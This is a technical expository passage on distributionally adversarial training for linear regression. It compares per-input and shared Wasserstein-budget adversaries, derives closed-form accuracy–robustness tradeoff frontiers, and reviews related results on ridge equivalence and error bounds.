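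## A second adversary: one budget shared across all inputs

So far, the adversary can move each input by at most ε_test. Suppose instead the limit applies only to the root-mean-square length of all the perturbations. The adversary can then leave some inputs alone and move others by more than ε_test. This changes the numbers in the tradeoff but few of the conclusions, and it simplifies the formulas.

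The 2-Wasserstein distance expresses this limit. It is the smallest root-mean-square distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into another. The adversary picks the worst distribution in the ball of radius ε_test around the original. As before, the labels stay fixed.

### How the adversary spends the budget

Let t be the length of the perturbation for a given input. The worst perturbation of that length still points along θ and raises the size of the error from |e| to |e| + t‖θ‖. The root mean square obeys the triangle inequality, so the root mean square of |e| + t‖θ‖ is at most √R + ε_test‖θ‖. The adversary reaches this bound by making t proportional to the error, t = ε_test|e|/√R, which enlarges every error by the same factor. After division by p, the risk is

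AR_shared = (√SR + ε_test‖θ‖/√p)².

Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues prove this formula in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* by penalizing the adversary for each unit of squared perturbation. If the penalty per unit is below ‖θ‖², the adversary can increase its gain without limit by moving an input further. Above ‖θ‖², the best perturbation is proportional to the error. The adversary uses exactly its budget when the penalty per unit is ‖θ‖² + ‖θ‖√R/ε_test.

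An adversary who moves every input by at most ε_test also respects the shared limit, so AR_shared is never below AR. Mehrabi and colleagues note that the same holds for Wasserstein distances of every order. With Gaussian errors, the two risks differ only in the interaction term, which AR multiplies by √(2/π). AR_shared is therefore at most 2/(1 + √(2/π)), or about 1.112, times AR, with equality when ε_test‖θ‖ equals √R. Dohmatob and Scetbon's constant of 1.1124 is the same number, because the second stage of their method minimises the shared-budget risk for the noiseless target.

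The adversary moves an input by 2ε_test if its error is two standard deviations, and by ε_test/2 if its error is half a standard deviation. For Gaussian errors, it moves about 32% of inputs by more than ε_test. The formula for AR_shared does not require Gaussian errors, because it contains only the mean squared error and the length of θ.

### The frontier in closed form

From here on, labels are again divided by √p. For a given length of θ, both risks are again lowest along θ₀, so the frontier consists of multiples sθ₀. Write a = (1 − s)V for the shortfall in length. The square root of the risk is then

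√(σ² + a²) + ε_test(V − a).

Its derivative with respect to a is zero when a/√(σ² + a²) = ε_test. The most robust predictor therefore has

(1 − s)V = ε_test σ/√(1 − ε_test²),

SR = σ²/(1 − ε_test²),

AR_shared = (σ√(1 − ε_test²) + ε_test V)².

These formulas hold until the shortfall reaches V, which happens at ε_test = V/√(V² + σ²). For larger budgets the zero vector, which ignores the inputs, is best, and both risks equal V² + σ². The threshold is the correlation between the label and the best clean prediction ⟨x, θ₀⟩.

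The rest of the frontier comes from minimizing the weighted sum λ·SR + AR_shared. Mehrabi and colleagues derive the same pair of fixed-point equations as Javanmard and colleagues, but without the factors √(2/π). They state separately that the solution may be the zero vector. At λ = 0 their equation for γ reduces to γ = ε_test A, so the most robust point has a closed form here. The table compares the two adversaries for σ = V = 1 and a budget of 0.5.

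| Predictor | Per-input adversary: s, SR, AR | Shared budget: s, SR, AR_shared |
|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | 1, 1.000, 2.048 | 1, 1.000, 2.250 |
| Best for equal weights (λ = 1) | 0.739, 1.068, 1.814 | 0.702, 1.089, 1.944 |
| Most robust | 0.517, 1.233, 1.758 | 0.423, 1.333, 1.866 |

Against the shared budget, the learner shrinks further than against the first adversary. It loses more accuracy (0.333 instead of 0.233) but gains more robustness (0.384 instead of 0.290).

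Optimizing against the wrong one of these two adversaries raises the risk by only about half a percent. The per-input optimum, 0.517θ₀, has a shared-budget risk of 1.874, against a minimum of 1.866. The shared-budget optimum, 0.423θ₀, has a per-input risk of 1.767, against a minimum of 1.758.

### Dimension and correlation

Mehrabi and colleagues plot the frontier for noise of variance 1, varying one quantity at a time. To study the effect of the dimension p, they use uncorrelated inputs, a budget of 1 and true coefficients drawn independently with variance 1/40. The curves change with p only because ‖θ₀‖² grows like p/40 while the noise stays the same. A budget of 1 is above the zero threshold for any signal strength, so the zero vector is the most robust predictor on every curve. For example, with 40 inputs and ‖θ₀‖² = 1, the frontier runs from risks of (1, 4) at θ₀ to (2, 2) at zero. With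 80 inputs and ‖θ₀‖² = 2, it runs from (1, 5.83) to (3, 3).

The example with correlated inputs has ten inputs, a budget of 1 and coefficients with variance 1/10, and the correlation between inputs i and j is ρ^|i−j|. All the curves start at the same point because the risks of θ₀ are σ² and (σ + ε_test‖θ₀‖)², whatever the correlation. The most robust end of the curve moves up and to the right as ρ rises from small to moderate values, then moves back as ρ rises further.

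That pattern probably depends on the θ₀ they drew. At small ρ the most robust predictor is zero, and both of its risks equal the variance of the label, σ² + θ₀ᵀΣθ₀. Averaged over random draws of θ₀, this variance is 2 for every ρ. For a single draw, it rises with ρ only if neighbouring coefficients tend to have the same sign.

The same paper also tests nonlinear predictors, which the linear frontier does not cover. The target is a random quadratic function of ten inputs, the predictors combine between 250 and 1000 random nonlinear features, and the adversarial risk is an approximation for small budgets. At a budget of 0.2, using more features lowered both risks but did not shorten the frontier, so the tradeoff remained, at least within this class of predictors.

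### Training against a shared budget

The matching training method minimises the same expression on the training sample,

(√((1/n) Σ eᵢ²) + ε‖θ‖)²,

where eᵢ is the residual of sample i. Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, study this method and its relatives in the proportional limit, using the convex Gaussian min-max theorem. They prove that the squared estimation error ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖² converges to a fixed number and give a scalar problem that determines it.

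For squared loss, the problem has four scalars, one fewer than for per-input adversarial training. Minimising the expression above is the same as minimising its square root, in which the penalty on θ is a separate term, so the four-scalar theorem of Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi applies. For other smooth losses the penalty does not separate, and Aolaritei and colleagues need two problems with up to four scalars each, as well as an upper limit on the budget. They also analyse a version that penalises the adversary's perturbations at a fixed rate instead of fixing the budget. This version needs only three scalars, or two for squared loss, but the rate must be high enough to keep the adversary's gain finite.

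They use the theory mainly to choose the budget. The learner computes the error curve from the scalar problem and picks its lowest point, instead of refitting the model for many budgets and comparing the results on held-out data. In simulations with V² = 1, noise variance 0.1 and 1.25 samples per coefficient, the predicted curve closely matched averages over five runs, even with only 500 coefficients. The predicted best budget was also correct when the inputs had Bernoulli or Poisson entries with the same mean and variance as the Gaussian ones. However, the scalar problem depends on the signal strength and the noise distribution, so a learner who does not know them must estimate them first.

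For squared loss there is a shorter route to the same answer. Setting the gradient of the training objective to zero gives

θ̂ = (XᵀX/n + κI)⁻¹Xᵀy/n, with κ = εr/‖θ̂‖,

where r is the root-mean-square training residual. Shared-budget training is therefore exactly ridge regression, with a penalty that depends on the fit. Varying ε produces every positive ridge penalty. One of them gives the posterior mean, which attains the lowest possible squared error, M. The budget for it is

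ε = √(M/δ)/V.

At δ = 2 and σ = V = 1, this budget is 0.455 and the standard risk is 1.414, slightly below the 1.420 from per-input training. In the simulated setting of Aolaritei and colleagues, the formula gives a best budget of 0.386 and a squared error of 0.186.

Their theorems cover only the estimation error, and they leave the tradeoff with adversarial risk to future work. For squared loss, the tradeoff follows from the ridge equivalence, because the length of a ridge estimate also has a known limit. With δ = 10, σ = V = 1 and a test budget of 0.5, training reaches a shared-budget risk of 1.924 at best. The best estimator at that δ, a rescaled ridge fit, reaches 1.911, and the minimum with unlimited data is 1.866. So training reaches the most accurate point on the finite-data frontier exactly but, like any ridge fit without rescaling, does not reach the most robust point.

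With unlimited data, training with a shared budget reaches the whole frontier. To obtain sθ₀, the learner trains with a budget of (1 − s)V/√SR, where SR is the standard risk of sθ₀. For the equal-weights point in the table, this budget is 0.286, close to the 0.293 for per-input training.

### One family of training methods

Stefansson and colleagues place both training methods in one family, indexed by an order k between 2 and infinity. Sample i gets its own budget tᵢ, and the adversary maximises

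(1/n) Σ (|eᵢ| + tᵢ‖θ‖)² subject to ((1/n) Σ tᵢᵏ)^(1/k) ≤ ε.

Setting k = 2 gives the shared budget. As k grows, large individual budgets are restricted more tightly, and at k = ∞ no tᵢ may exceed ε, which gives per-input adversarial training. This maximum provably equals the worst average loss over a Wasserstein ball of order k around the training data. Orders below 2 are useless for squared loss because an adversary could concentrate the whole budget on a tiny fraction of the data distribution, and the average loss would grow without limit as that fraction shrank.

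Raising the order k restricts the adversary more, so the worst-case loss falls. With Gaussian errors, the population risk for every order lies between AR and AR_shared, which differ by at most 11.2%.

The choice of k matters more when there are more parameters than samples. For every k, training with a small enough budget returns the minimum-norm fit. The threshold for this is the same for all k > 2 and higher for k = 2. In the Gaussian model, the threshold for per-input training slowly goes to zero as n grows. The threshold for k = 2 tends to a positive constant because it depends on an average over samples rather than on the most extreme sample. For δ = 0.5 and σ = V = 1, this constant is 0.775, so training with a shared budget below that value adds no robustness, however large the dataset.

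Stefansson and colleagues also prove error bounds that hold for any sample size. They bound the in-sample error, which is the average squared difference between the fitted and true noiseless values at the training inputs. For k = 2 and ε > 2‖Xᵀw‖/(√n‖w‖), where w is the vector of label noise, the bound is

(1/n)‖X(θ̂ − θ₀)‖² ≤ 6ε‖θ₀‖‖w‖/√n + 2ε²‖θ₀‖².

The same bound holds for other orders, with a different average of the noise. If the dimension is fixed, the inputs are bounded and the noise is Gaussian, a budget of order 1/√n meets the condition with high probability. The error then falls at least as fast as 1/√n. For adversaries who can change every entry of the input by a fixed amount, the rate improves to 1/n if the inputs are not too strongly correlated. Simulations with k = 2, 3, 6 and ∞ showed both rates, with little difference between the orders.

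The required budget does not depend on the noise level, because multiplying w by a constant changes neither side of the condition. This is an advantage over tuning by the scalar problem, but in the proportional limit, where the condition becomes ε > 2/√δ, the bound is too loose to be useful. With σ = V = 1 and fewer than six samples per coefficient, every budget that meets the condition is so large that training returns the zero vector. The bound does not drop below the error of always predicting zero until there are about 160 samples per coefficient. Stefansson and colleagues name the proportional limit as a direction for future work.

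### Which conclusions survive

With a shared budget, as with a separate budget for each input, any label noise creates a tradeoff at every positive budget, but without noise there is no tradeoff at small budgets. The thresholds and the size of the tradeoff change by factors that come from the mean absolute value of a Gaussian variable.

| | Per-input adversary | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| No noise: θ₀ is most robust up to | √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 | 1 |
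| No noise: zero is most robust from | √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 | 1 |
| With noise: rise in SR at the most robust point, small budgets | (2/π)ε_test²σ² | ε_test²σ² |
| With noise: zero is most robust from | √(π/2) · V/√(V² + σ²) | V/√(V² + σ²) |

Without noise, there is no range of budgets in which partial shrinkage is best. The square root of the shared-budget risk is then (1 − s)V + ε_test sV, which is linear in s, so the minimizer jumps from θ₀ to zero as ε_test passes 1. The transition is gradual under the per-input adversary because that adversary cannot move budget from inputs with small errors to inputs with large ones.

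For small budgets, the most robust predictor still loses about as much clean accuracy as it gains in robustness. Under a shared budget, the loss of accuracy is exactly σ²ε_test²/(1 − ε_test²), regardless of the signal strength, until the budget is large enough that the zero vector is the most robust predictor. Under the per-input adversary, the loss is only approximately independent of the signal strength.
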